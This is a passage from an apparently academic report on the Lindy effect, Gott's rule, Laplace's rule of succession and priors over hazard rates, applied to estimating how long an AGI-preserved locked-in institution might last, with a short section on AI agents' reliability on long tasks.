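In *Antifragile*, Taleb presents the Lindy effect in terms of things that gain strength from shocks. A government that survives an attempted coup, for example, may learn how to prevent the next one. This produces the Lindy effect only if the shocks are frequent enough to learn from and mild enough to survive, and the lessons accumulate. If the learning stops, the hazard rate levels off and expected remaining life stops growing. The narrow claims require much more, because the hazard rate has to halve every time the age doubles, which is about thirteen times between a hundred years and a million.

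Long survival is poor evidence that any such strengthening took place, because the survivors may have been sturdy from the start. Taleb himself remarks that "those technologies that were prone to aging are already dead", which is an explanation by selection.

### Losing the weak members first

Convicts are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out of prison. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, point out that this can happen even if no individual's risk is falling. The released convicts might consist of two groups, "the reformed and the incorrigible", each with a constant hazard rate. The incorrigible return to prison sooner, so the reformed make up a growing share of those still free.

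Vaupel and Yashin plot a numerical example in which 80% of the population have a hazard rate of 6% per unit of time and the rest have a rate of 1%. The rate for the whole population starts at 5% and falls to 2.2% by time 50 and 1.4% by time 75, although no individual's rate has changed. It can never fall below 1%, the rate of the sturdier group, so this Lindy effect eventually ends.

A more varied population can sustain the effect for longer. If constant hazard rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, survival in the population comes to follow a Pareto curve with an exponent of 1. Ord shows that the effect survives even if the members wear out, with each member's hazard rate rising as a power of its age, provided they differ enough in how large that rate is. When the rates rise in direct proportion to age, the exponent is 2. *The Median Residual Lifetime*, which uses the durations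 of strikes as its example, covers constant hazard rates that follow a gamma distribution (a flexible family of skewed curves), in which case the median remaining lifetime rises in a straight line with age.

All of this takes a population whose members differ in durability, and enough failures among them to change its make-up.

### Wandering towards a fatal threshold

Ord describes another mechanism, which Taleb proposed in 2021. Everything of a certain kind starts out equally robust. Its robustness then rises and falls at random, with no tendency either way, and it ends when its robustness falls to a fatal threshold. Things that have lasted a long time are probably far above the threshold. A random walk typically takes four times as long to cover twice the distance, and in the long run the chance of having survived halves each time the age quadruples. The exponent is therefore 1/2, and the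 median remaining lifetime is three times the age. This mechanism doesn't require things to learn from shocks or to differ from one another at the start.

But this mechanism requires that robustness has no downward trend and no ceiling. *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate* (Aalen and Gjessing, 2001) shows that with either one, the Lindy effect fades away as the hazard rate settles at a constant. Let σ be the typical size of the random change in robustness over a year. If robustness also drifts downwards by an average of μ a year, the hazard rate settles at (μ/σ)²/2. If it has no drift but can never be more than L above the threshold, the hazard rate settles at π²σ²/(8L²).

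By these formulas, an institution whose hazard rate has settled has an even chance of lasting another million years only if its downward drift is less than about 0.12% of the typical yearly change. If there is a ceiling instead of a drift, the ceiling must be at least 1,300 typical yearly changes above the threshold.

How the hazard rate changes over time also depends on how far from the threshold something starts. Death rates after a heart attack are very high at first and then drop sharply. Aalen and Gjessing suggest that this is because patients start close to the threshold, where some die and others soon move away. Something that starts far from the threshold has a low hazard rate at first, because it is very unlikely to fail until it has had time to wander that far. If it starts 100 typical yearly changes away, with no drift and no ceiling, its hazard rate rises for about 3,800 years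 before it begins to fall. A well-built institution's risk of failure could therefore rise every year for several millennia.

### In the record or only in the estimate

Ord distinguishes a Lindy effect that appears in recorded lifetimes from one that exists only in an observer's estimates. Many insects, frogs and grasses show the first kind, because their death rates fall over much of their lives. They are as perishable as people, so Taleb is wrong to restrict the effect to nonperishable things.

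The hazard rate also falls with age for statements in Wikipedia articles. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, measured how long statements in 107 articles lasted before a meaningfully different one replaced them, and fitted a Weibull distribution to each of several groups of statements. In a Weibull distribution, the hazard rate is proportional to age raised to the power k − 1, so it falls with age if k is below 1 and is constant if k equals 1. Karhade found k below 1 in every Wikipedia group. This supports only the broad claim that the hazard rate falls with age, not the claim that it falls as fast as in a Pareto distribution. With k at 0.6, for example, a tenfold increase in age reduces the hazard rate by a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of ten in a Pareto distribution.

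We can seldom tell from a record of lifetimes which mechanism produced it. Among Norwegian couples who married in 1960, 1970 and 1980, the divorce rate rose over the first years of marriage and then declined somewhat. Perhaps the typical marriage goes through a crisis that either ends it or strengthens it. Vaupel and Yashin obtain a similar curve by mixing couples whose risk rises steadily with couples who never divorce, so that no couple's risk rises and then falls. Aalen and Gjessing obtain it from marriages that drift between good and bad periods. To decide between such explanations, we would have to inspect individual cases closely or run repeated trials on the same case, as Ord says of sturdiness in general.

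The estimated kind of Lindy effect needs no record, as in Ord's example of an isotope of unknown half-life. No experiment could refute this effect, so we have to judge it by whether the observer's prior and model are reasonable. If the observer knows the true distribution of lifetimes, either both kinds of Lindy effect are present or neither is.

Atoms of a single isotope with a known half-life don't show the Lindy effect, because their expected remaining life is the same at every age. A mixed collection of isotopes does show it, because the unstable ones decay first. The single isotope is therefore a counterexample to Taleb's view that the effect holds at every level of detail, for each type of car as well as for cars in general. *Antifragile* says the expected remaining life of perishable things shrinks with age, but Taleb's appendix gives them a constant hazard rate, which would keep it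 the same.

Adult humans are different again, because their hazard rate rises exponentially in later life. Ord shows that a uniform distribution over the size of the hazard, from zero to a maximum, can outweigh growth at any fixed power of age, but not exponential growth. The exponential rise explains why an 80-year-old can expect fewer remaining years than a 40-year-old, even without a hard upper limit on the human lifespan.

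### AI agents on long tasks

Since locked-in values would depend mostly on AGI to preserve them, it would be useful to know whether AI systems become more reliable the longer they run. The closest evidence concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without supervision. On 4 February 2026, Ord reported an analysis by Gus Hamilton of test results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Hamilton fitted Weibull distributions to the agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person takes to do them. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6 for most, and it changed little as models improved. For humans it was about 0.37.

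For a task ten times as long as one with a 50% chance of success, the chance of success is 0.1% with a constant hazard rate, about 6% with k = 0.6, and about 20% with the human value of k. The order reverses for a task a tenth as long as the 50% task, where the chance is 93% with a constant hazard rate, 84% with k = 0.6, and 74% with the human value.

The data, which ran up to the since-superseded Claude Opus 4.5, didn't settle the shape of the curve. METR's own log-logistic model fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and its estimate of the longest task an agent completes 99% of the time was twenty times as long. The decline might also come from mixing tasks an agent understands with tasks it doesn't, which would be another case of the weak failing first.

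The analysis is about failure at tasks, not changes in values. An agent could finish its work even though its values had drifted, or give up on a programming problem with its values intact.

### What each mechanism would require of a locked-in institution

A locked-in institution could grow sturdier under stress only if it kept meeting threats it could learn from. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" describes leaders who become steadily more secure, but a power that has already eliminated its rivals has fewer threats to learn from. The institution would also need to learn without changing its values. Getting better at defeating rebellions doesn't make an AGI's reading of the constitution more stable, and the total hazard rate can't fall below the rate from risks that don't decline.

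Robustness could wander in the way Taleb describes only if it could rise without limit and had no tendency to decay. Regularly reloading the original AGI could prevent decay, but it would also restore the original's weaknesses, which might cap robustness. The hazard rate could then be extremely low without continuing to fall. If upgrades instead kept increasing robustness indefinitely, the institution might never reach the threshold, but its designers would have to allow upgrades to the system they are trying to keep constant.

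Selection can remove weak institutions only when many compete, and a single global institution has no rivals. Competition before the lock-in might have removed weaker contenders, but it would have selected for the ability to win power, and an institution that can win power may not be able to preserve its values for a million years.

Copies of an AGI inside the institution are a poor substitute for rivals. If the copies are identical, there are no weaker ones to lose, and if they differ in their values, value drift has already begun. Spare copies can even make the hazard rate rise with age at first, which is the reverse of the Lindy effect. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of a machine that runs as long as either of two unequal components works. Its hazard rate starts at zero, rises as it becomes more likely that one component has already failed, and after some age exceeds the rate of the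 better component alone. It then stays above that rate but gradually falls back towards it. Replacing failed copies would prevent the rise, but wouldn't by itself make the hazard rate fall with age.

Even when an observer can watch only one institution, each century it survives is evidence against the higher hazard rates it might have had.

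## Lifetimes when the hazard rate is unknown

How much that evidence matters depends on which hazard rates seemed possible at the start and how probable each was. If the hazard rate is an unknown constant, the observer can update a prior over a whole range of rates and average the survival curves, as in the example with two possible rates.

### Laplace's rule and the unit of time

The oldest version of this method is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. Suppose something has happened on all n occasions so far, with the same unknown probability each time. Under a uniform prior, which treats every value of that probability as equally likely, the chance that it happens next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance that it happens on all of the next m occasions is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

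Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. The philosopher John Norton recounts that Laplace dated the beginning of history to 5,000 years ago. That makes about 1.8 million sunrises, so the odds on another tomorrow are about 1.8 million to one. But the same rule gives only an even chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 5,000 years, which is Gott's "as long again" in discrete form.

Many people have found this too pessimistic. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan calculated that after 100 confirming cases, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all agreeing, which he called "at variance with all our notions" (quoted in Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). As the number of further cases grows, the probability that they all agree goes to zero, so anyone who adopts the uniform prior is certain from the outset that every run will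 end. The philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to a similar result for finite populations, which his contemporaries saw as a serious setback for Laplace's programme (Zabell 1989).

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed correcting Laplace's rule by reserving half of the prior probability for the hypothesis that there are no exceptions. After ten confirming cases, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 2 chance that the next eleven will all agree, while Haldane's version gives 23 in 24.

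Institutions raise a further problem, because their history doesn't divide naturally into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. Ada counts the decade as one trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of being quiet. Byron counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because each applies a uniform prior to a different length of trial. Before seeing any data, Ada would have given a quiet decade a 1 in 2 chance, and Byron 1 in 11.

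For a newly founded institution, the estimates from Laplace's rule depend heavily on the unit of time. Applied to years, the rule gives the institution an even chance of ending in its first year and about a 1 in a million chance of lasting a million years. Applied to centuries, it gives an even chance of ending in the first century and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting a million years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an online essay, attributes the rule's tendency to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events to the 50% probability it assigns to the first time step.

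### A hazard rate spread evenly from zero to a maximum

Ord moves to continuous time by replacing the probability per trial with a constant hazard rate λ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, K. If λ were known, the chance of lasting t years would be e^(−λt). Since it isn't, we average over all the possible rates:

S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ e^(−λt) dλ = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

Once Kt is much larger than 1, the exponential term hardly matters and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt), which is the Pareto curve with an exponent of 1. The hazard rate that this averaged curve implies is the effective hazard rate:

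effective hazard rate at age t = 1/t − K/(e^(Kt) − 1).

If K is 1% a year, the effective rate starts at 0.5% a year and falls to 0.42% at age 100, 0.1% at age 1,000 and one in a million at age one million. It falls because, although each candidate rate λ is constant, its weight shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), so the higher rates lose weight fastest.

Other priors also make the effective rate fall. Barlow, Marshall and Proschan proved in 1963 that a mixture of lifetimes with falling hazard rates also has a falling hazard rate, with constant rates as the limiting case, as *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021) reports. How fast the effective rate falls depends on how much of the prior lies close to zero, because only rates of about 1/t or less leave a good chance of lasting t years. The uniform prior up to 1% gives rates below one in a million a probability of 1 in 10,000,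 which is also the probability it gives to lasting a million years.

This is a weakness of the uniform prior. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, another online essay, points out that the prior makes a probability between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Yet many events, such as those that happen only in rare edge cases, have probabilities in the lower range. An institution's failure would be one of these events if its designers had removed every common cause of failure.

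Ord's result also requires that λ can be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose instead that λ cannot be lower than some hazard floor ε, perhaps because some cause of failure cannot be removed. The survival function is then (e^(−εt) − e^(−Kt))/((K − ε)t), and the effective hazard rate at large t is approximately ε + 1/t. While the institution is much younger than 1/ε years, the 1/t term dominates and the floor makes almost no difference. Long after that age, the observer has ruled out nearly all rates except those close to the floor, so survival decays exponentially again.

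With K at 1% and a floor of one in a million, the chance of lasting 10 million years is about 1 in 2 billion, compared with 1 in 100,000 without a floor. An observer who watched the institution for its first 10,000 years would have almost no way to tell whether there was a floor.

### Gamma priors and a rule without a time unit

The gamma distribution makes it easy to vary how much probability lies near zero. It has a shape, α, and a scale, β, which here is a number of years. The average hazard rate is α/β, and

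S(t) = (1 + t/β)^(−α).

If the institution survives for T years, the observer replaces β with β + T. The effective hazard rate at age t is α/(β + t), and for large t the survival curve has the Pareto form with exponent α. The table gives three gamma priors, each with a mean hazard rate of 0.5% a year.

| Shape α | Median lifetime | Mean lifetime | Chance of a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 166 years | 400 years | 1 in 6 million |
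| 1 | 200 years | infinite | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1/2 | 300 years | infinite | 1 in 100 |

Three people could agree on the average hazard rate and nearly agree on the median lifetime of locked-in values, yet their estimates of the chance that the values last a million years could differ by a factor of more than 60,000.

The middle row uses an exponential prior, which Sozou proposed in 1998 to explain why people discount delayed rewards less steeply the further off they are. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains that a survival function also works as a discount function, because a reward with a 60% chance of arriving is now worth 60% of its value.

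Sevilla and Erdil use the scale-free prior for the hazard rate λ so that the forecast doesn't depend on the time unit. Its density is proportional to 1/λ, which is the limit of a gamma prior as both parameters go to zero. With this prior, after N events in T years, the probability of no event in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−N).

An institution that still exists has had no endings, so N is zero and the formula gives it a survival probability of 1 for any finite time. This happens because the 1/λ prior puts unlimited weight on rates near zero, and a record without failures cannot offset it. Sevilla and Erdil call this result absurd and recommend adding one "virtual" event, which gives a survival probability of 1/(1 + t/T).

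This is Gott's rule again, with T as the present age. They derive it in two ways. The first applies Laplace's rule to ever shorter time steps. The second starts from a simplified measure of how complex each possible history is, and gives a lifetime of k steps a prior weight of about 1/k², the same prior that Caves found for lifetimes. They also note that adding the virtual event has the same effect as assuming the observer was equally likely to look at any time.

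In Sevilla and Erdil's main example, earthquakes in Chile, the data soon matter more than the prior. Given only the last three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, the 1/λ prior puts the chance of no such earthquake in the next 7.5 years at 38%, while Laplace's rule applied to months puts it at 24%. With fourteen earthquakes, and Laplace's rule applied to years, the figures are 44% and 39%. A locked-in institution can end only once, so we can't build up a similar record while it lasts. Sevilla and Erdil also warn against using their rule when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Both warnings apply to a million-year forecast for a century-old institution.

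### Three analysts

The following example is original to this report. Three analysts must estimate how long a newly founded institution will last. They know only that its hazard rate is constant and at most 1% a year.

One of them uses a uniform prior from 0 to 1%. The others use log-uniform priors, which give equal probability to each tenfold range of rates. This is the scale-free 1/λ prior with limits at both ends. Their upper limit is 1%, but one has a floor of 1 in 100 million a year and the other a floor of 1 in a trillion. For a log-uniform prior with floor ε,

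S(t) = [E₁(εt) − E₁(Kt)]/ln(K/ε),

where E₁ is a standard function called the exponential integral. At a million years this is close to [ln(1/(εt)) − 0.577]/ln(K/ε).

| Prior | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of a million more after surviving a century | Chance of a million more after surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1% | 0.01% | 0.016% | 1% |
| Log-uniform, floor 1 in 100 million | 29% | 31% | 47% |
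| Log-uniform, floor 1 in a trillion | 57% | 60% | 74% |

The two log-uniform results can be approximated by counting tenfold ranges of the hazard rate. The span from 1% down to 1 in 100 million contains six such ranges, and two of them lie below one in a million, where surviving a million years is likely. With the lower floor, there are ten ranges, and six lie below one in a million. The exact chances are slightly lower than these fractions because rates just below one in a million still leave a considerable risk.

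The analysts have the same information, so the difference between their estimates of 1 in 10,000 and better than even comes entirely from their priors. A century of observation barely narrows the gap, because it is evidence only against rates of around 1% a year, and the disagreement is about rates far below that. Even after ten thousand years without failure, their estimates would still differ greatly.

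None of the three priors is a neutral expression of ignorance. The uniform prior makes a hazard rate above 0.1% nine times as likely as one below it, which is hard to defend for something designed to last. The log-uniform priors avoid this, but their results depend on a floor that no observation could reveal. Lowering the floor to 1 in 10^100 would raise the chance of lasting a million years to 96%, and no particular floor is an obvious choice.

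If the analyst with the uniform prior applies Haldane's remedy here too, reserving a 1% probability that the institution is permanent or nearly so, the chance of it lasting a million years rises from 0.01% to about 1%.

### Why the mean can be infinite

When the hazard rate λ is unknown, the mean lifetime is the average of 1/λ over the prior, so very low rates raise the mean far out of proportion to their probability.

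| Prior | Median | Mean | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1% | 159 years | infinite | 10% | 0.01% | 1 in 10 million |
| Log-uniform, floor 1 in 100 million | 56,000 years | 7.2 million years | 79% | 29% | 1 in 3 million |
| Log-uniform, floor 1 in a trillion | 5.6 million years | 43 billion years | 87% | 57% | 27% |

The uniform prior has by far the shortest median and the lowest chance of lasting a million years, but it is the only one with an infinite mean. Under this prior, each tenfold range of hazard rates adds 230 years to the mean. For example, the range from 0.01% to 0.1% adds as much as the range from 0.1% to 1%, because it is a tenth as probable but implies lifetimes ten times as long. There are infinitely many such ranges as the hazard rate approaches zero, so the mean is infinite.

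It grows very slowly, however. Rates between 1 in a trillion and 1% contribute only 2,300 years. The rest of the infinite mean comes from rates below 1 in a trillion, which this analyst gives a probability of 1 in 10 billion. If nothing could last longer than a trillion years, the mean would be about 2,360 years.

With a log-uniform prior, each tenfold range of hazard rates has the same probability but adds ten times as much to the mean lifetime as the next higher range. With the floor at 1 in a trillion, nine-tenths of the 43-billion-year mean comes from rates within a factor of ten of the floor. Lowering the floor tenfold would make the mean about nine times as long but raise the chance of lasting a million years only from 57% to 61%. For gamma priors, the mean is finite only if the shape is greater than 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, a machine learning paper,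 requires the same condition in its proof that a stream of future rewards has a finite total value.

### A model of lock-in with one yearly chance of ending

Most discussions of lock-in give no hazard rate. One exception is a rough model in an online forum post, where a locked-in state has an average chance k of ending in any year. Its expected duration is then (1/k) − 1 years, so if k is one in a million, the expected duration is 999,999 years.

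The post's guess for k is a roughly 50% interval from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 100,000. The higher figure comes from the 99.999% reliability that telephone and computer systems aim for, though the post acknowledges that this measures temporary downtime, not permanent failure. The lower figure is a guess that AI systems might be many orders of magnitude better than people at preventing catastrophes. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily reduce k, though, because an AI that maintains some state only as a means to another goal may abandon it on finding a better means.

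The author uses the model to compare risks. A finite expected duration limits an outcome's expected harm, so a more probable but shorter-lived outcome may matter more than a very unlikely one that could be terrible for an almost unlimited time.

This comparison is very sensitive to how we handle uncertainty about k. Suppose k has a log-uniform distribution over the guessed range. The average value of k is then about 6 in 10 million, and putting that into the formula gives an expected duration of 1.6 million years. Using the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale gives 316 million years. Averaging the durations over the whole distribution, which is the correct way to find the mean, gives 62 billion years. The median duration changes much less, from 219 million years with the midpoint value to 178 million with the full distribution.

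If one lock-in has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and another that is equally bad per year has a 10% chance and would last a million years, the less likely one matters more when its expected duration is above 100 million years. Its expected duration is far below that threshold when one averages k first, three times the threshold at the midpoint, and 620 times the threshold with the full distribution.

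Even 62 billion years could be far too low. A 50% interval leaves half of the probability outside it, and if a quarter of the probability is on values of k below 1 in a trillion, those values alone add at least 250 billion years to the mean. The post concludes that its analysis should shorten estimates of lock-in by at most a few orders of magnitude. That seems about right for a typical duration, but the mean depends on values of k that the post barely tries to estimate.

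### Uncertain discount rates

Economists faced the same problem with discount rates, which shrink the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argues that when the correct long-run rate is uncertain, one should average the discount factors (the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps after t years) rather than the rates. Scenarios with high rates soon contribute almost nothing to that average, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible rate.

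The mathematics is the same for hazard rates as for discount rates. For the institution whose hazard rate was equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year, the effective rate starts at about 0.5%, falls to 0.28% after a century, and is almost exactly 0.01% after a thousand years. Weitzman also shows that when every candidate rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the candidate rates, weighted by their current probabilities. It therefore stops falling only when the observer is certain of the hazard rate.

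Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applies the idea to a survey of 2,160 economists. Their opinions about the right discount rate differed so widely that the effective rate declined significantly over time, even if each economist believed in a constant rate.

Gollier (2014) reports in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* that Britain, France and Norway use this method to evaluate long-term policies. He objects that no social preference within the standard framework of discounted expected utility supports it in general. His objection is about how to value future benefits, so it doesn't apply to survival, where averaging survival probabilities over the possible hazard rates gives the overall probability of survival.

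Weitzman himself notes a limitation that is more serious for lock-in, which is that his result requires differences between the scenarios to persist. If rates tend to return very slowly to some average, the result can hold for the "far-distant" centuries but fail for the "far-far-distant" millennia.

All three analysts assumed that the institution's hazard rate never changes. Suppose instead that its circumstances change so much that each century's rate is an independent draw from the analyst's prior. Surviving one century then provides no evidence about the next. With the log-uniform prior and a floor of 1 in a trillion, the chance of surviving any one century is 96.5%. The chance of surviving ten thousand in a row is about 1 in 10^153, compared with 57% under the same prior when the rate was fixed. Uncertainty about a hazard rate makes very long survival plausible only if a low rate is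 likely to stay low.

### Events that cancel an effect

Tarsney also uses a constant yearly rate, r, but it covers all events after which the world no longer depends on whether an earlier intervention succeeded. Some of these events destroy the state that the intervention aimed to bring about, while others would have brought it about anyway. The chance that no such event has happened by time t is e^(−rt). For locked-in values, r would therefore combine the institution's hazard rate with the rate at which the same values would have prevailed without it.

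Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing threats to civilisation with spending it on public health in poor countries. If humanity eventually settles other stars, and his other cautious assumptions hold, reducing threats does more expected good only if r is below about 0.0135% a year. If humanity stays on Earth, r must be below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. He finds no good way to estimate r, and assuming a rate of 1 in 100 million instead of 1% increases the expected value of reducing threats by more than 17 orders of magnitude. He also suspects that r is higher for attempts to change institutions or values than for attempts to prevent extinction, because such changes are easier to undo or to achieve later.

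Allowing for uncertainty makes the case for reducing threats much stronger. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to put the probability of space settlement below 1 in 1,000, or to put the probability that r is one in a million or lower, given settlement, below 1 in 1,000. Even if both probabilities are only 1 in 1,000, reducing threats is at least 47 times as good in expectation as public health. He notes that an unknown r behaves like a rate that declines over time, as in Weitzman's result.

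He sets only a minimum probability for favourable values of r, because with a complete prior the answer would depend on the shape of its tail, and he has no data on that. The same approach gives a lower limit on the chance of a long lock-in. Anyone who gives a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 to a constant annual hazard rate of one in a million or less must give a million-year lock-in at least a 1 in 2,700 chance. The analyst with the uniform prior gives such rates a probability of only 1 in 10,000. This method doesn't give an upper limit, however, and someone who doubts that the rate would stay constant could reject the premise.

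Tarsney is uneasy about conclusions that rest on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. He suggests measuring this dependence by finding how much probability must be removed from the best and worst outcomes before the preferred option changes. The uniform prior's infinite mean fails this kind of test, because removing the longest-lived 1 in 10,000 outcomes makes the mean finite and leaves no lifetime much above a million years.

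### Which figure to report

The median is the right figure for judging whether an institution will probably outlast a given date. It depends little on the extreme tail, so it is almost useless for estimating the chance that the institution lasts a million years, as the three gamma priors show.

The mean lifetime is appropriate when the stakes add up at a steady rate for as long as the institution lasts and one wants their expected total. It should be reported with the hazard floor or maximum duration used to calculate it, and with the share contributed by the longest-lived possibilities. If the stakes grow over time, the mean lifetime is not enough to determine the expected total. For example, if an institution spreads through space at a constant speed, the volume it controls grows with the cube of its age. At a constant hazard rate λ, the expected total of that volume over the institution's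 lifetime is proportional to 1/λ⁴, so a rate ten times lower makes the total ten thousand times larger.

In most discussions of lock-in, people disagree about the prior or care about different spans of time, so they need the whole survival curve. A single figure would not show, for example, that the log-uniform prior with a floor of 1 in 100 million gives a higher chance of survival than the uniform prior at a thousand years and at a million years, but a lower chance at two billion years.

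## Applying arguments from age to something that has not begun

The three analysts could make a forecast on the day the institution was founded because each had a prior. Gott's rule and the Lindy effect also require the current age of whatever is being forecast. A future lock-in has no age, and the people most interested in its lifetime want an estimate before it starts.

Age is the only length of time in Gott's formula, so it sets the scale of every forecast. The forecast therefore changes as an institution ages, even though the institution may otherwise stay the same. One day after its founding, the rule gives it an even chance of lasting another day, a 1 in 366 chance of lasting another year, and a 1 in 365 million chance of lasting another million years. The chance of lasting another million years is 1 in a million after the first year and zero at the moment of founding.

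Switching to a scale-free prior doesn't solve this. The 1/T² prior that Caves found behind the rule puts unlimited weight on lifetimes close to zero, so at the founding it gives no usable forecast until someone sets a minimum lifetime. If the minimum is a day, the chance of lasting a million years is 1 in 365 million. If it is a year, the chance is 1 in a million.

Laplace's rule has a similar gap before any time has passed. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) uses a generalised version of the rule to forecast when AGI will arrive. It needs a "first-trial probability", the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. Davidson chooses a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, and finds that this input affects his results more than any other. Before the first year is over, this input alone determines the forecast.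 The equivalent for a lock-in is the chance that it ends in its first year, which has to be estimated from something other than its age.

### The wedding and the tour bus

Gott excludes from his rule the case of a wedding guest, who observes a marriage at its beginning. In a passage that Monton and Kierland quote, he imagines a guest announcing, one minute after the vows, that the marriage has less than 39 minutes to go. The rule would make this 97.5% likely. But the marriage is only a minute old because the guest was invited to see it begin, so its age is no evidence of how long the couple will stay married.

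Monton and Kierland point out that the rule can sometimes be used even when somebody has brought you to see a special event. Suppose a ranger at their geyser park takes a visitor to see a geyser that shoots purple liquid exactly once in each eruption. They arrive in time to see it, and the visitor learns how long the geyser has been erupting. The visitor has no idea whether the purple liquid comes early or late in an eruption, so this age is as informative as any other geyser's. A wedding is different because it always comes at the start of a marriage.

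Their next example involves a tour bus. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that a visitor knows that all geysers erupt either for one hour or for ten years, and thinks the two equally likely. The bus brings the visitor to watch a geyser start, and leaves after ten minutes. Let h be the hypothesis that geysers erupt for an hour, and e the evidence that this one erupted for the first ten minutes. Both hypotheses guarantee e, so P(e | h) and P(e) are both 1. By Bayes's rule,

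P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e) = 1 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

The visitor has learned nothing about how long geysers last.

Now suppose the bus happens to pass a geyser in the first ten minutes of its eruption. Those minutes are a sixth of a one-hour eruption but only about 1 part in 526,000 of a ten-year one. Monton and Kierland conclude that the visitor should now favour the shorter duration, and with these numbers the odds are about 88,000 to 1. Caves would object that a passing bus is also more likely to find a long eruption in progress, and that this cancels the effect. But both sides agree about the visitor who came to see the eruption start.

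Anyone who assesses a lock-in at its founding is in that visitor's position. People are asking about lock-in now because they think AGI may be near, and the timing of their question doesn't depend on whether the resulting institution will last fifty years or a trillion. Monton and Kierland quote Bostrom's condition that anyone using Gott's method must be convinced that the period in which they could have made the observation is longer for things that last longer. Someone who can ask the question before the lock-in begins doesn't meet this condition.

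A founder who waits a year learns something from the institution's survival, because it might have failed. If its hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year, surviving the first year raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 50.2%. This is very weak evidence for a long life, whereas under Gott's rule the institution's youth would be a reason to expect an early end.

The doomsday argument of Brandon Carter and John Leslie, which Monton and Kierland distinguish from Gott's, can be applied to a lock-in that has not begun. According to this argument, our early position in history should make us expect intelligent life to end sooner than we had thought. Applied to lock-in, it would give us reason to doubt that a lock-in full of people would last a trillion years, because almost everyone would then live during it and we would be remarkably early. The argument depends on how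 many observers the lock-in contains, so it gives no reason to doubt the durability of one that contains hardly any. Some also object that our existence is itself evidence that there are many observers, though this objection is disputed.

### Starting the clock earlier

We could try to fill in the missing age by counting from the start of something older that the lock-in would continue. The table applies Gott's rule to several candidates, using their ages in 2026.

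| What has aged | Age | Chance of another million years |
|---|---|---|
| A newly founded institution | 1 year | 1 in a million |
| AI research, from 1956 | 70 years | 1 in 14,000 |
| The US Constitution, from 1789 | 237 years | 1 in 4,200 |
| The human species | 200,000 years | 1 in 6 |
| Life on Earth | about 3 billion years | 99.97% |

People who use the Lindy effect for shorter forecasts also have to choose a starting date, but the choice often matters less. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, recommends the effect as a default for predicting how long AI will keep improving at its present rate, if the forecaster is truly ignorant of the causes. The post notes that the rapid improvement goes back at least to 2017, but most people "sort of arbitrarily" count from 2019. Counting from 2019 gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years, and counting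 from 2017 gives 18%. For lock-in, the choice of starting date can make a million more years look almost impossible or almost certain.

Davidson's choice of starting date suggests a way to narrow the options. He starts counting when serious research on AI began, usually taken to be 1956, with 2000 as an alternative. Earlier years without AGI would be poor evidence of how hard it is to build, because hardly anyone was trying. Likewise, a year of survival is good evidence about a lock-in only if whatever survived faced the same kinds of danger and survived by the same means, and no institution has yet spent a year using AGI to preserve its values.

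An older thing's age might still provide weaker evidence, but only if that thing is the one whose future is in question and the causes of its past survival will continue to operate. Gott's own examples show why the causes matter. He observes that when a Greek writer listed the Seven Wonders of the World, the pyramids were already by far the oldest, and they are the only ones still standing. Monton and Kierland suspect that this example persuades us because we suppose some durable feature, such as sturdy construction, has preserved the pyramids and will keep them standing. Gott's official argument doesn't use that inference. Gott also advises travellers to choose a ship that has already completed many voyages, which is sensible, but much less so if the owner has just replaced the hull, the engine and the crew.

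The human species is a poor comparison on both counts. It has survived while its members held many different values, so its age is no evidence that any particular values will last. The species could outlive a locked-in constitution, and an AGI could keep enforcing one after the species had died out. People survived by having children and spreading across the continents, neither of which keeps an AGI's goals fixed, so the 1 in 6 figure is at best an estimate for the species.

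The age of life on Earth is even less relevant. Gott's rule gives life a 75% chance of lasting another billion years here, but *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), a paper on searching for alien technology, estimates that the Earth will probably stay habitable for a billion years or less. The paper also argues that the Earth's past may be a poor guide to how long technology will last, because a technological civilisation could in theory survive natural catastrophes indefinitely. If so, the clocks in the table could mislead in either direction.

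### The Founders' values under AGI

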